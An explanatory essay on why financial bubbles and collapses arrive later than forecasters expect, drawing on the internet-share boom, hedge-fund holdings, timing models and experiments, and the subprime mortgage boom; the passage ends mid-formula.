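# Why financial collapses arrive later than expected, and how to judge forecasts that missed the date

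## Why a visible weakness does not set a date

A financial bubble is a price well above what an asset's future income can justify, held up by buyers who expect to resell. Many bubbles end in a collapse, which is a fast, large fall in prices or a wave of defaults. Familiar cases include the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, the South Sea bubble of 1720, the internet shares that peaked in early 2000, and the American mortgages that failed from 2007. Warnings about the last two appeared in print years before the collapse.

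A boom can continue even when many people see that it is fragile, meaning that a modest shock would cause large losses or defaults. *Bank of America* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that 34% of the fund managers in the bank's November 2026 survey named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy, up from 23% a month earlier. Yet *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those holding less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October. Fragile booms can continue partly because of how debts fall due and partly because of what it costs to bet against a rising price.

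### Leverage and refinancing

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets, multiplies gains and losses on the owner's own stake. Suppose an owner buys an office building for 100, using 80 of debt and 20 of their own money. If the price falls by 10%, the owner still owes 80, so their stake halves from 20 to 10. A 20% fall wipes out the stake. A 10% rise increases it by half, which is why borrowing looks so attractive in a boom.

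Leverage can also turn a small fall into a large one. A fund with assets of 100 and debts of 80 has a stake of 20, so its assets are five times its stake. If the assets fall to 90, the stake falls to 10 and the ratio rises to nine. To get back to five, the fund must sell assets worth 40 and use the money to repay debt. If many funds do this together, they push prices down further. *Financial Crises*, a survey by Claessens and Kose for the International Monetary Fund, describes this spiral of forced sales and notes that a small shock is enough to start it.

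When a forced sale starts depends largely on the loan's terms. Suppose the building earns 5 a year after costs and the owner owes 80 at 5% interest, or 4 a year. The owner can pay the interest indefinitely but could never repay the 80 out of income when it falls due. If the loan runs for five years, the owner has no principal to repay until year five, even if the building's price has dropped in the meantime. Some contracts let the lender act sooner. A broker who lends against shares can usually demand more cash as soon as their price falls, which can force a sale long before the loan would otherwise end. With an ordinary bond or fixed-term mortgage, the timing depends mainly on the due date.

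Even on that date a default may not follow, because most large borrowers refinance, or roll over, by taking on a new debt to pay off the old one. Say the price has fallen to 90 by year five and lenders will advance 80% of the value. The new loan is 72, so the owner must find another 8 to repay the original 80. A partner may contribute it, or a second lender may supply it at a higher rate. The original bank may simply renew the full 80 to avoid recording a loss, a practice called evergreening. The loan then passes its due date although the building's finances have not improved. Outsiders may not know that a date has passed if the debt is held by an off-balance-sheet vehicle, a separate legal entity whose assets and debts do not appear in its sponsor's main accounts.

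The shorter a borrower's loans, the more often lenders must decide whether to renew them. A borrower with ten-year debts spread evenly over time must refinance a tenth of them each year, while one with one-year debts must refinance all of them. In a talk transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *This Time Is Different* (2009), the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who compiled an eight-century history of financial crises with Carmen Reinhart, called short-term debt a unifying theme of those crises. He also described how, as debts grow, lenders ask for higher interest, and the borrower keeps the cost down for now by borrowing for three years instead of ten, then for two, then for one. Each shorter term gives lenders more chances to refuse.

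### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The American economist Hyman Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorted borrowers by how far their income covers what they owe.

- **Hedge** borrowers can pay both interest and principal out of income.
- **Speculative** borrowers can pay the interest but not the principal, so they must roll the debt over.
- **Ponzi** borrowers cannot pay even the interest, and must borrow more or sell assets to meet it. The name comes from Charles Ponzi, a swindler who paid early investors with later investors' money, though a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's sense need not be a fraud.

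The office building can illustrate all three types of borrower. With an income of 9 a year, its owner could clear the debt of 80 in about twelve years and would be a hedge borrower. With an income of 5, the owner would be a speculative borrower. With an income of 3, the owner is 1 short of the interest in the first year and borrows it, so the debt rises to 81. If lenders keep agreeing to this at the same 5%, the debt reaches about 93 after ten years. If the building's price stays at 100, the owner's stake shrinks from 20 to about 7. Yet the lenders have received every interest payment in full, so someone who looked only for missed payments would not see the weakness.

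Minsky's 1992 text describes banks, along with governments and companies that have short-term debts, as "typically hedge units". That contradicts the definition just before it, because a bank cannot repay all its depositors out of its income. Minsky seems to have meant "speculative".

A borrower can also move from one class to another without any change in the asset. If the owner with an income of 5 has to refinance the 80 at 7%, the interest rises to 5.6, which is more than the income, and the speculative borrower becomes a Ponzi borrower. Minsky expected this to happen widely when a central bank tightens money to fight inflation in an economy full of speculative debt. Borrowers short of cash would then have to sell what they own, and asset values would probably collapse. Minsky also held that prosperity itself shifts an economy from hedge finance towards the two weaker kinds over "a protracted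 period of good times", but the paper does not give the length of that period. He added that governments had become much readier to step in than they were in 1929–1933.

### Runway

A company that spends more than it earns can fail without any loan falling due. Its runway is how long its cash will last at its present rate of spending if it raises no more. A firm with $10bn in cash that burns $5bn a year has a runway of two years.

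Suppose that after a year, with $5bn left, the company raises another $10bn. It now has enough cash for 36 more months, so the date it runs out moves to month 48. If its burn immediately doubles to $10bn a year, the $15bn lasts 18 months, until month 30. If the burn had doubled at month 12 without the new money, the cash would have run out at month 18.

A forecaster who read the first set of accounts and wrote "24 months" did the division correctly. But the answer holds only if nobody puts in more money and spending stays the same, and a young company in a boom rarely meets either condition. The largest single change in the example, from month 24 to month 48, came from a decision by investors. A reader can use the accounts to estimate when the company will next have to ask for money, but they are much less useful for predicting whether investors will agree.

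### What it costs to bet against a boom

People who think a price is too high can try to profit from its fall, and in principle their selling brings it down. They usually do this by short selling, which means borrowing an asset, selling it, and hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. A trader who shorts a share at 100 and sees it fall to 40 makes 60, less the fee for borrowing it. If the share first rises to 150, the trader is down 50 and must post more cash with the broker to keep the position open. A trader who cannot post the cash has to buy the share back at 150 and gains nothing when it later drops to 40.

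The buyer of a credit default swap pays a regular premium and receives a payout if a named debt defaults. Suppose cover on $100 of debt costs $2 a year for five years. If the borrower defaults within that time and creditors recover $40, the swap pays $60. The buyer can lose at most the $10 in premiums, but receives nothing if the borrower defaults in year six.

Both bets have a carrying cost for each month they are held before they pay off. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) presents a model in which such costs, together with uncertainty about when others will act, lead rational traders to delay the bet. Professional investors can also be penalised for staying out. According to a *Financial Times* commentary of November 2026, summarised by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *全球基金经理遭遇AI投资难题* (2026), some fund managers had been replaced for holding less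 technology than the index. Some funds with little exposure to the boom had trailed their benchmarks for three years but beaten them over the latest three months.

Even traders with plenty of money may prefer to wait. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, modelled a price that keeps growing quickly after some unknown moment when the asset's real prospects stop justifying it. Informed traders notice this one after another, without knowing whether they are among the first or the last. Each controls too little money to move the market alone, so the price collapses only when a certain share of them have sold. Each trader therefore risks missing the remaining rise by selling too soon, or losing their gains from the bubble by selling too late.

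How long should such a trader stay? In lecture slides on the model, Brunnermeier gives the condition for selling as

*h* ≥ (*g* − *r*) / *β*

Here *h* is the hazard rate, the probability that the bubble bursts in the next period given that it has not burst yet. The price grows at rate *g*, safe investments earn *r*, and *β* is the share of the price that a crash would remove. If the bubble grows 20 percentage points a year faster than safe investments and a crash would take 40% of the price, the trader should sell once the hazard rate reaches 0.5 a year, or roughly a 4% chance each month. A trader who is certain the price is absurd but puts the chance of a crash at 2% a month does better by staying in.

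The bubble also lasts longer because informed traders notice it at different times. If it takes two years for all of them to notice, and half must sell to break the price, then the bubble lasts a year even if each sells on the day of noticing. Each waits a while after noticing, so it lasts longer still. When the traders' views are spread widely enough, their selling never breaks the bubble, and it lasts until something outside the market ends it. By then all of them may know that the price is too high. The model explains the delay but does not measure it, because nobody can directly observe when a real bubble began or how much selling would end it. The model also assumes that there are many overoptimistic buyers on the other side of the trades.

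It does explain why the event that ends a boom can seem too minor to have done so. News matters if it gives the waiting traders a common moment to sell, regardless of its bearing on the asset. If too few sell, the price recovers, and the failed attack strengthens the bubble for a time. Reinhart and Rogoff (2012), in *Causes of Financial Crises Past and Present*, found that booms have ended either with a real shock to the economy or when the rise petered out. Either way, the fall in prices exposes owners who had counted on further gains to carry their debts.

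### Three claims inside one forecast

A bearish forecast may contain three claims, and it helps to take them apart.

1. **The price claim:** the price is too high.
2. **The collapse claim:** a collapse will come.
3. **The date claim:** it will come by a given date.

The price claim depends on comparing the price with the income the asset can plausibly earn. That comparison is already hard to settle. Claessens and Kose report that formal statistical tests are mostly too weak to tell a bubble from a justified price rise.

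A claim that a collapse is coming also needs a mechanism, such as owners with little equity or borrowers who depend on refinancing, because a price can be too high and never crash. For example, a price that is 50% too high comes back into line with income in a little over five years if it stays flat while income grows by 8% a year. A collapse can also happen without a bubble, because lenders who lose confidence can bring down a borrower with sound assets and short-term debts.

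To predict the date of a crisis, a forecaster must know when particular lenders, investors or officials will change their minds. In the interview reposted as *Here is outstandingly keen insight from economist Professor Ken Rogoff* (2010), Rogoff thought one might fairly reliably foresee a crisis within five to ten years but could hardly narrow the window further. He added that many who were said to have called the 2008 crisis precisely had been predicting one for years. Similarly, he said in *Ken Rogoff Says Crises Are Like Heart Attacks, Predicting Timing Is Tough* (2011), a good cardiologist can assess the risk of a heart attack but can hardly say when it will strike.

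Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, has estimated the chance that American shares are in an AI bubble without predicting when it would end. In January 2026 he did not think they were in one. By November he put the chance at 70%, mainly because companies had gone from buying back their own shares to selling new ones. By his count, net sales came to $2.4 trillion in twelve months. Lichtenberg points out that SpaceX accounted for $2.2 trillion of that, because Lamont's method counts a company at its full market value when it lists. Without SpaceX, net sales were $192bn, compared with net buybacks of $69bn the year before. Lamont called the market possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued", and declined to say that it had peaked.

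Prices were already falling as he spoke. In October, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, had been up as much as 18.7% for the year. By 20 November it was down more than 2% for the year, roughly 17% below that high, according to Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* (2026). Brad Conger, chief investment officer of the investment firm Hirtle & Co., could name no single trigger and said expectations had just been too high. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's public pension fund, pointed to rising rents even for old AI chips and thought there was no AI bubble, at least not yet.

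## Internet shares, 1996 to 2002: investors who saw the bubble and stayed in

The best-known warning about the internet boom came more than three years before the peak. On 5 December 1996, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave a dinner speech in Washington, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996), which dealt mostly with the central bank's history and duties. He asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", and mentioned Japan's long slump, but did not answer the question. He added that a collapsing bubble need not concern central bankers if it did not threaten production, jobs or price stability, and that the crash of 1987 had done the economy little harm.

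Taken literally, Greenspan's words did not claim that prices were too high or that a collapse would come, and he gave no date. Many listeners still took him to mean that prices were too high. The economist David Jones told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that Greenspan was looking ahead to a market so high that he could not raise interest rates without crashing it. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.64% the next day, according to Elfenbein (2014), in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*. That was a small fall after a rise of more than 64% in two years. Nobody was yet talking about a "dot-com bubble", as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune.

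The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller had forecast the long-run return on shares that year using regressions, which estimate from past data how one quantity moves with another. According to a Project Syndicate column, Shiller expected the S&P 500 to lose value after inflation over the decade to January 2006, and investors to earn about nothing even with dividends included. The usual return was roughly 6% a year. The columnist says these arguments persuaded Greenspan to give his speech, admits to having believed them too, and concludes that Shiller was wrong. The index roughly doubled between January 1996 and January 2006, while consumer prices rose by less than 30%.

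The S&P 500 stood at 744 when Greenspan spoke. It peaked at 1,527 on 24 March 2000, more than 39 months later, then fell 49% to 777 on 9 October 2002. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many more technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. If a collapse means a fall of at least 40% from the peak, both indexes collapsed.

Yet even at its low in October 2002, the S&P 500 was 4% higher than on the day of the speech. After the peak, it did not close below its speech-day level of 744 until February 2009, during the next financial crisis. *Party Like It's ... 1996*, a 2009 post on the finance blog Calculated Risk, recorded a close of about 735 on the 27th of that month. Consumer prices had risen by about a third since the speech, so the index was about 26% lower in real terms. The Nasdaq was 21% lower in real terms that month, according to the R Street Institute's *Alan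 Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*.

Greenspan later said that an investor who sold on the day of his speech would have missed another 80% rise, which Fortune (2025) corrects to nearly 100%. A seller who moved into short-term government debt would have trailed badly for years but been ahead by October 2002. By then the S&P 500 had risen 4% in almost six years, plus dividends of less than 2% a year, while the debt had paid about 4% a year.

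Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, ranked Nasdaq shares by price relative to the company's sales. The most expensive fifth quadrupled in about two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of the year. Cheaper shares largely escaped both the rise and the fall. In slides on the same work, Brunnermeier and Nagel cite an estimate by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson that investors in internet shares had to believe earnings would grow by about 3,000% in ten years, or 41% a year, and accept a return of zero over that time. The estimate's starting point already assumed the profit margins of established companies. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that in April 1999 the market valued Priceline, a website that sold air tickets, at $30bn, more than all the major American airlines together.

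Professional investors could do this arithmetic too. According to the standard theory of efficient markets, they should have sold such shares, or sold them short, until the price fell. Two lines of research explain why they did not.

### Clients who withdraw from a losing fund

Most professional investors manage other people's money. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a model around this fact in 1997. In their model, good fund managers know what an asset is worth, and bad ones are gambling. Clients cannot tell which they have hired, so when the price moves against a fund, they reasonably conclude that its manager is more likely to be bad, and some withdraw their money.

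Brunnermeier (2014), in *Asset Pricing under Asymmetric Information*, restates the model in lecture slides. A manager buys an asset that is too cheap, and it gets cheaper still before it recovers. The size of the fund is then

*F*₂ = *F*₁ − *aD*₁(1 − *P*₂/*P*₁)

Here *F*₁ is the money in the fund at the start and *D*₁ is the part of it that the manager put into the asset. The price falls from *P*₁ to *P*₂, and *a* measures how strongly clients react. Suppose a fund invests all of its 100 in the asset and the price falls by 20%. If *a* is 1, the fund shrinks to 80 from the loss alone. If *a* is 2, it shrinks to 60, because clients withdraw another 20. To pay them, the manager has to sell a quarter of the holding just when it is the best bargain.

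A sensible manager foresees this and invests less. With only 50 invested, the same fall costs the fund 10, and clients withdraw another 10. The manager can pay them from the 50 held in cash and still have 40 to buy more at the lower price. Someone who shorts an overpriced share faces the same problem if the share keeps rising. In both cases, the people best placed to correct a price have a reason to hold back, especially when they expect the error to grow before it shrinks.

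Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy into the internet boom, and in 1999 Tiger sold virtually all its remaining technology shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate from the returns of Jaguar, Tiger's offshore fund, that it had even bet against technology shares, with a short position equal to about 12% of its net shareholdings. In October 1999 Tiger extended the wait for withdrawals from three months to six, but clients still withdrew about a quarter of Jaguar's assets in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the fund, just as technology shares began to tumble.

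At the end of 1998, Soros Fund Management held a similar share of its portfolio in technology stocks to Tiger. In the spring of 1999 its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, was predicting that the internet bubble would burst. He later said he had been too early. In the third quarter the firm raised technology from less than 20% of its shareholdings to about 60%. Its Quantum Fund profited from the last stage of the boom and attracted new money, then suffered losses and withdrawals when prices fell. Druckenmiller resigned in April 2000. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote his explanation, which refers to the nine innings of a baseball game: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

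Tiger closed after staying out of technology shares. The Soros firm bought them and survived, although its manager lost his job. This contrast fits Shleifer and Vishny's account, but two firms are weak evidence. Tiger had other troubles, including heavy losses on the Japanese yen in 1998 and a large stake in US Airways. Omega Advisors, also one of the largest managers in Brunnermeier and Nagel's sample, held few technology shares too and stayed in business.

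### Why an informed trader might buy

Fear of withdrawals can explain why a manager would not short internet shares. It does not explain why a manager who thought them absurdly expensive would own them, and Brunnermeier and Nagel make this point about their own findings. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model of waiting traders does offer a reason. Its traders have no clients to fear, and together they have enough money to bring the price down at any time. As before, the price grows at a rate *g*, safe investments earn *r*, and a crash removes a share *β* of the price. Three more quantities determine how long the traders wait:

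- At an unknown moment the asset's real value stops keeping up with the price. In each year that this has not yet happened, it happens at a rate *λ*.
- From that moment, informed traders notice at an even pace, and it takes *η* years until all of them have done so.
- The price breaks when a share *κ* of them have sold.

If the real value grows at the safe rate from then on, a bubble that is *T* years old has *β* = 1 − exp(−(*g* − *r*)*T*), where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*. If selling has not made the price collapse by the time *β* reaches a fixed maximum, something outside the market does.

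Suppose every trader waits the same length of time between noticing the bubble and selling. A trader who has just noticed it might be the first, in which case the bubble has a long time left, or nearly the last, in which case it could burst tomorrow. Each week the bubble survives, the trader can rule out some of the earliest dates on which it could have started, but the latest date on which it could collapse also gets a week closer. The second effect is stronger, so the hazard rate, the chance of an imminent collapse, slowly rises.

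The trader sells when the hazard rate *h* reaches (*g* − *r*)/*β*, the condition given earlier. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that at the moment of selling

*h* = *λ* / (1 − exp(−*ληκ*))

If this is set equal to (*g* − *r*)/*β*, the size of the bubble when it bursts is

*β* = (*g* − *r*)(1 − exp(−*ληκ*)) / *λ*

Suppose the price grows at 25% a year and safe investments at 5%, both compounded continuously, and *λ* is 0.1 a year. All informed traders notice the bubble within four years (*η*), and three quarters of them (*κ*) must sell to break the price. Then *ληκ* is 0.3, and the hazard rate at which traders sell is 0.1/0.259, or 0.39 a year. The bubble bursts when it makes up 0.2/0.386, or 52%, of the price, which takes 3.7 years. Three quarters of the traders have noticed after three years, so each trader waits about eight months after noticing before selling.

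In this example, the hazard rate is about 0.33 a year, or a little under 3% a month, on the day a trader notices the bubble. The extra return makes it worth staying in until the rate reaches 0.39 eight months later, even though the trader knows throughout that the price may fall by half.

These numbers satisfy the model's assumptions. Because *λ* is smaller than *g* − *r*, no trader wants to sell before noticing the bubble. If the bubble's maximum size is 80% of the price, selling bursts it before it reaches that size. The table changes only how long the traders take to notice.

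| Years until all have noticed | Each trader waits | Bubble lasts | Crash removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 weeks | 1.6 years | 28% |
| 4 | 8 months | 3.7 years | 52% |
| 6 | 23 months | 6.5 years | 72% |
| 8 | 35 months | 8.0 years | 80% |

In the last row, the traders' selling never bursts the bubble. Only 64% of them have sold when it reaches its maximum size and an outside event ends it. In the other rows, most of the delay occurs because traders are slow to notice the bubble, and the rest because they deliberately wait to sell.

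Abreu and Brunnermeier give two reasons why traders may not sell at once even if everyone knows that the bubble must end by a certain date. In theory, each trader would plan to sell just before that date, then, expecting the others to do the same, just before that, until nobody held the asset. First, each step in this reasoning brings the collapse forward to a time when the bubble is smaller, so traders have less to lose by staying and less reason to take the next step. Second, the traders lack a shared starting point. In the four-year example, three quarters of them know about the bubble after three years, but it takes six years until three quarters know that three quarters know, and the price has collapsed by then.

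A date known in advance cannot get traders to sell together either. If they all agreed to sell on some Friday the 13th, each would do better by selling on the Thursday. Only a surprise, such as a sudden fall in prices, can get them to sell at the same time. Traders pay attention to whatever they think other traders are watching. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that traders watched trade figures in the 1980s and Greenspan's statements in the late 1990s.

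### What the hedge funds held

Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for rich clients and institutions, and they can usually borrow and sell short. That makes them the closest thing in real markets to the model's informed traders. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied them using the quarterly reports of American shareholdings that any institution managing more than $100m must file with the regulator. They picked managers from lists published before 1998, to avoid favouring funds that later did well, and dropped firms whose main business was not running hedge funds. That left 53 managers, including Soros and Tiger, with combined shareholdings of $31bn to $50bn between 1998 and 2000.

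As a group, these managers held proportionally more technology shares than the market did. At the peak in March 2000, the most expensive fifth of Nasdaq shares made up 31% of their shareholdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. They had cut back after late 1998, but in the third quarter of 1999 they raised these shares from 16% to 29% of their holdings, while the market's weight rose only from 14% to 17%. The shares almost doubled over the next five months.

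The disclosures omit short positions, so the funds might also have been betting against technology shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this by comparing the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. The returns on an index of funds from the five largest managers moved as if technology made up 49% of the funds' net shareholdings, more than the disclosures suggested. These funds did sell short, but mainly to protect themselves against a fall in the overall market. Specialist short sellers began betting against technology in particular only after July 1999, and they managed about 0.3% of all hedge fund money.

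The hedge funds were also good at timing their sales of individual technology shares, which peaked at very different times. Of the 1,019 shares that Brunnermeier and Nagel counted as peaking in 1999 or 2000, 389 peaked before the end of 1999, 285 in the first quarter of 2000 and 345 later. One quarter before a typical share's peak, the funds owned 0.54% of the company. They had cut this to 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling as the price fell. They often moved the money into other technology shares that were still rising.

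Brunnermeier and Nagel measured what this was worth by building an imaginary fund that copied the managers' technology holdings each quarter. It beat shares of similar size, price and recent performance by about 4.5% a quarter, or about 4.1% after trading costs. The managers' other shares did no better than comparable ones.

This makes it less likely that the managers simply failed to see the bubble, because managers who believed in the prices would have had no reason to sell each share near its peak. It does not prove that they saw the bubble and stayed in on purpose. Brunnermeier and Nagel accept that they can hardly separate skill from luck over only twelve quarters, and the 4.5% figure is statistically significant by a loose standard but not by the usual stricter one. The managers also timed individual shares much better than they timed the sector, since they still held a higher proportion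 of technology shares than the market did when the sector peaked. The model has only one asset, so it cannot distinguish between these two skills.

The 53 managers owned only about 0.3% of all American shares, too little to hold up the market or bring it down, but larger institutions could do both. According to *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), hedge funds bought technology shares most aggressively from 1997 to March 2000, but mutual funds and independent investment advisers put in the most money. In March 2000 institutions of many kinds sold together, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before. The model ends similarly, with informed traders selling to less informed ones until the buyers can buy no more.

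It is less clear what made the institutions sell in that month. The Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6% on 21 March 2000, three days before the S&P 500 peaked. In a table of 23 historical bubbles, Brunnermeier lists the internet boom as one of only four that a central bank clearly pricked. The table records no lending boom, banking crisis or severe recession for it. Venture capitalists and shareholders had financed the boom, so there were few lenders who could refuse to renew a loan. But many internet companies needed new money from investors to cover their losses, and falling share prices made it harder to raise.

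### The waiting game in a laboratory

In real markets nobody can see when a bubble began or when each trader noticed it, but an experimenter can set both. For *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) recruited 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, to play a trading game that paid them an average of about $15 each. Groups of six watched the price of an imaginary asset rise by 2% every half second or so. In each of these periods there was a 1% chance that the asset's true value would stop growing. After it stopped, each player received a message that the price was now above the true value. The messages arrived at random over the next 90 periods in one version of the game and over the next 50 in another. The round ended once three players had sold. Those three received the price at which they sold, and the other three received only the true value.

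Each session had 45 rounds, and Brunnermeier and Morgan analysed the last 25, by which time the players' behaviour had settled. The table shows how many periods players waited after their message.

| | Messages spread over 90 periods | Messages spread over 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Wait predicted by theory | 23 | 5 |
| First seller | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Second seller | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| Third seller | 12.3 | 6.7 |
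| Estimate for all players | 17.3 | 11.0 |

The last row accounts for players who were still waiting when the round ended, because leaving them out makes people look more impatient than they were. On either measure, players knowingly held an overpriced asset. They held it longer when the messages were more spread out, which supports the model's central prediction. The exact waiting times fit the model less well. By the estimate for all players, people waited less time than predicted in the first version and about twice as long as predicted in the second.

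In a third version, with messages again spread over 90 periods, players could see each sale as it happened. Theory predicts that the first sale will make everyone else rush to sell, and they nearly did. The second seller followed the first after 4 periods on average, and the third came 2 periods later. When sales were hidden, the gaps were 23 and 15 periods. Real markets lie between these two cases, since traders can see prices and volumes but seldom know who is selling or why.

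Players also sold sooner the longer the price had been rising before the true value stopped growing, and some sold before receiving any message. The theory does not explain either behaviour. In more than a tenth of the rounds with widely spread messages, three players had sold while the true value was still growing. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that people lock in a gain once it reaches a level they are happy with. A follow-up study, *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, found that people waited longer when they had to choose their selling time in advance than when they watched the price climb. The study attributes this to anxiety that grows after the message arrives.

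If nervousness makes people sell early, real traders may be less patient than the traders in the model, and something else must have helped keep the internet boom going. One possibility is pressure from clients who punished managers for lagging behind, which the students in the experiment didn't face. The experiment also doesn't explain why the price rises in the first place, because a computer raised it whatever the players did.

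### What the model leaves out

Abreu and Brunnermeier take the rising price as given in much the same way. Their overoptimistic buyers believe in a "new economy" and will absorb a fixed amount of selling, but the model does not explain where these buyers come from or when they might lose confidence. In the basic version, informed traders' sales do not affect the price until it collapses, so nobody can learn from a gradual decline. The model also leaves out companies issuing new shares in response to high prices. Internet companies did this on a large scale, which gave the buyers more to absorb.

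The model also assumes that informed traders all agree the asset is overpriced once they have noticed. Abreu and Brunnermeier admit that real professionals disagreed about whether the 1990s had brought a new era of faster productivity growth. They expect such disagreement to make bubbles last even longer. But the disagreement also raises the possibility that there was no bubble, or a much smaller one than hindsight suggests.

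Pastor and Veronesi argue for this view in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004). They start from the fact that uncertainty about a company's future growth raises the value of its shares. Take a share that will pay a dividend of 1 next year, and suppose investors require a return of 10%. If the dividend is certain to grow by 5% a year forever, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20. Now suppose that growth will be either 2% or 8%, with equal probability. The share is worth 12.5 in the first case and 50 in the second, or about 31 on average. Expected growth is still 5%, but the fair price is more than 50% higher. If investors then learn that growth will be 2%, the price falls by 60%, even though nobody made a mistake.

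Pastor and Veronesi calculate how uncertain investors would have had to be to justify Nasdaq prices at the peak, and find that level of uncertainty high but plausible. They say it would also explain why these shares swung so widely from day to day. On this account, the crash of 2000 to 2002 reflected bad news about a new technology, and the investors who stayed in were taking a reasonable gamble.

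The hedge funds' record is some evidence against the view that prices were fair. If they were, nobody should have been able to sell one technology share after another near its peak, except by luck. Ofek and Richardson's estimate is stronger evidence, because uncertainty about growth does not explain a willingness to earn nothing for ten years. Neither covers the whole market, though, and the case for a bubble is strongest for the most expensive internet shares in 1999 and early 2000.

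The case for a bubble is weakest for American shares in general in December 1996, when Alan Greenspan gave his "irrational exuberance" speech. The S&P 500 dipped below its speech-day level at times over the next few months, but since then it has closed below that level only for a couple of weeks in early 2009. How late the collapse was therefore depends on the starting date. The collapse began more than three years after the speech, but about two years after early 1998, when the most expensive technology shares began to quadruple.

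## American subprime mortgages, 2002 to 2008: loans that depended on refinancing

Shareholders financed most of the internet boom, so there were few loans that could end it by falling due. Mortgages financed the housing boom that followed, and their terms strongly affected when it ended.

One of the first detailed warnings came on 5 August 2002, when Dean Baker, an economist at a Washington think tank, published *The Run-Up in Home Prices*. Baker (2002) calculated that American house prices had risen 29% since 1995 after inflation, while rents had risen less than 10%. He found nothing in incomes, demographics or interest rates to explain the gap. More rental homes stood empty than at any time since records began in 1960. Baker expected house prices to follow rents "in the months ahead", rising more slowly at first and then falling. He estimated that they would drop 11% if half the gap closed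 and 22% if all of it did. He also predicted a surge in mortgage defaults that could strain the financial system.

The surge in defaults came about five years later. According to the S&P/Case-Shiller national index, house prices rose by almost half between the warning and their peak in mid-2006, then fell 27% by early 2012. At that low, the average house still cost slightly more in dollars than when Baker wrote, but about 15% less after inflation.

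Many experts disagreed with Baker at the time. In October 2003, his *An Analysis of The Harvard Center’s Case Against the Housing Bubble* answered a Harvard study that called the housing market sound. The study argued that incomes had risen almost as fast as house prices between 1991 and 2001, and that house prices rarely fell in dollar terms.

On 16 June 2005, about a year before the peak, *In come the waves* (The Economist, 2005) called the worldwide rise in house prices "the biggest bubble in history". Another article in the same issue, copied in internetional.se's *Houseprices*, warned that bubbles had always lasted "for longer than rational folk believed possible". The next day the economics blogger skirchner (2005) replied that Australia's experience suggested prices would flatten rather than collapse, and found the magazine's cover reassuring because its covers were so often wrong.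 A reader joked that The Economist had predicted 20 bubbles when there had been only three.

Millions of Americans had mortgages that they could keep up only if house prices rose, whereas flat prices do little harm to a household with an ordinary mortgage.

### A loan designed to be replaced

Subprime mortgages went to people with poor credit records, many of whom had no savings for a deposit. *The Panic of 2007* (Gorton, 2008) reports that lenders made $190bn of these loans in 2001 and $625bn in 2005, when they made up a fifth of all mortgage lending. Lenders turned about 80% of the 2005 loans into bonds and sold them to investors, including off-balance-sheet vehicles that relied on short-term debt.

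Few subprime borrowers could have afforded a rate high enough to cover the risk of lending to them for 30 years, so lenders usually offered a rate that was fixed for two or three years and then floated. In Gorton's example from 2006, the rate starts at 8.64% and after two years becomes LIBOR, a benchmark for loans between banks, plus 6.22 percentage points. With LIBOR at 5.4%, that makes 11.62%. The first rate was not especially low compared with rates on ordinary mortgages, though people often call it a "teaser".

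Borrowers were supposed to refinance before the higher rate applied. Within five years, they had refinanced at least half of the subprime loans made between 1998 and 2006, and as many as 80% of some types. Penalties for early repayment discouraged them from refinancing too soon. About 80% of subprime loans carried such a penalty, compared with 2% of ordinary mortgages.

Suppose a household earning $4,000 a month borrows the full price of a $200,000 house at the rates Gorton gives. It pays $1,558 a month for the first two years, or 39% of its income. If it keeps the loan after that, it must pay $1,985 a month, or 50%. The table shows its position after two years if lenders will lend 90% of a house's value and refinancing costs $5,000 in fees and penalties.

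| | Prices rise 10% a year | Prices stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the house | $242,000 | $200,000 |
| Debt still owed | $196,900 | $196,900 |
| Largest new loan | $217,800 | $180,000 |
| Cash after refinancing | $15,900 left over | $21,900 short |
| Monthly payment from then on | $1,696 | $1,985 |

If prices rise, the household takes out another loan at 8.64% and never pays the higher rate. It also has enough spare cash to make nine monthly payments with no income. If prices stay flat, it needs $21,900 to refinance and does not have it. Selling would not clear the debt, because the sale would raise $188,000 after a 6% agent's fee, which is $8,900 less than the household owes.

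Gorton argues that this design gave the lender a choice that normally belongs to the borrower. After two years the lender could offer a new loan or refuse and take the house. In his model, the lender's expected profit is

*E*(*L*₁) + *γE*(*L*₂)

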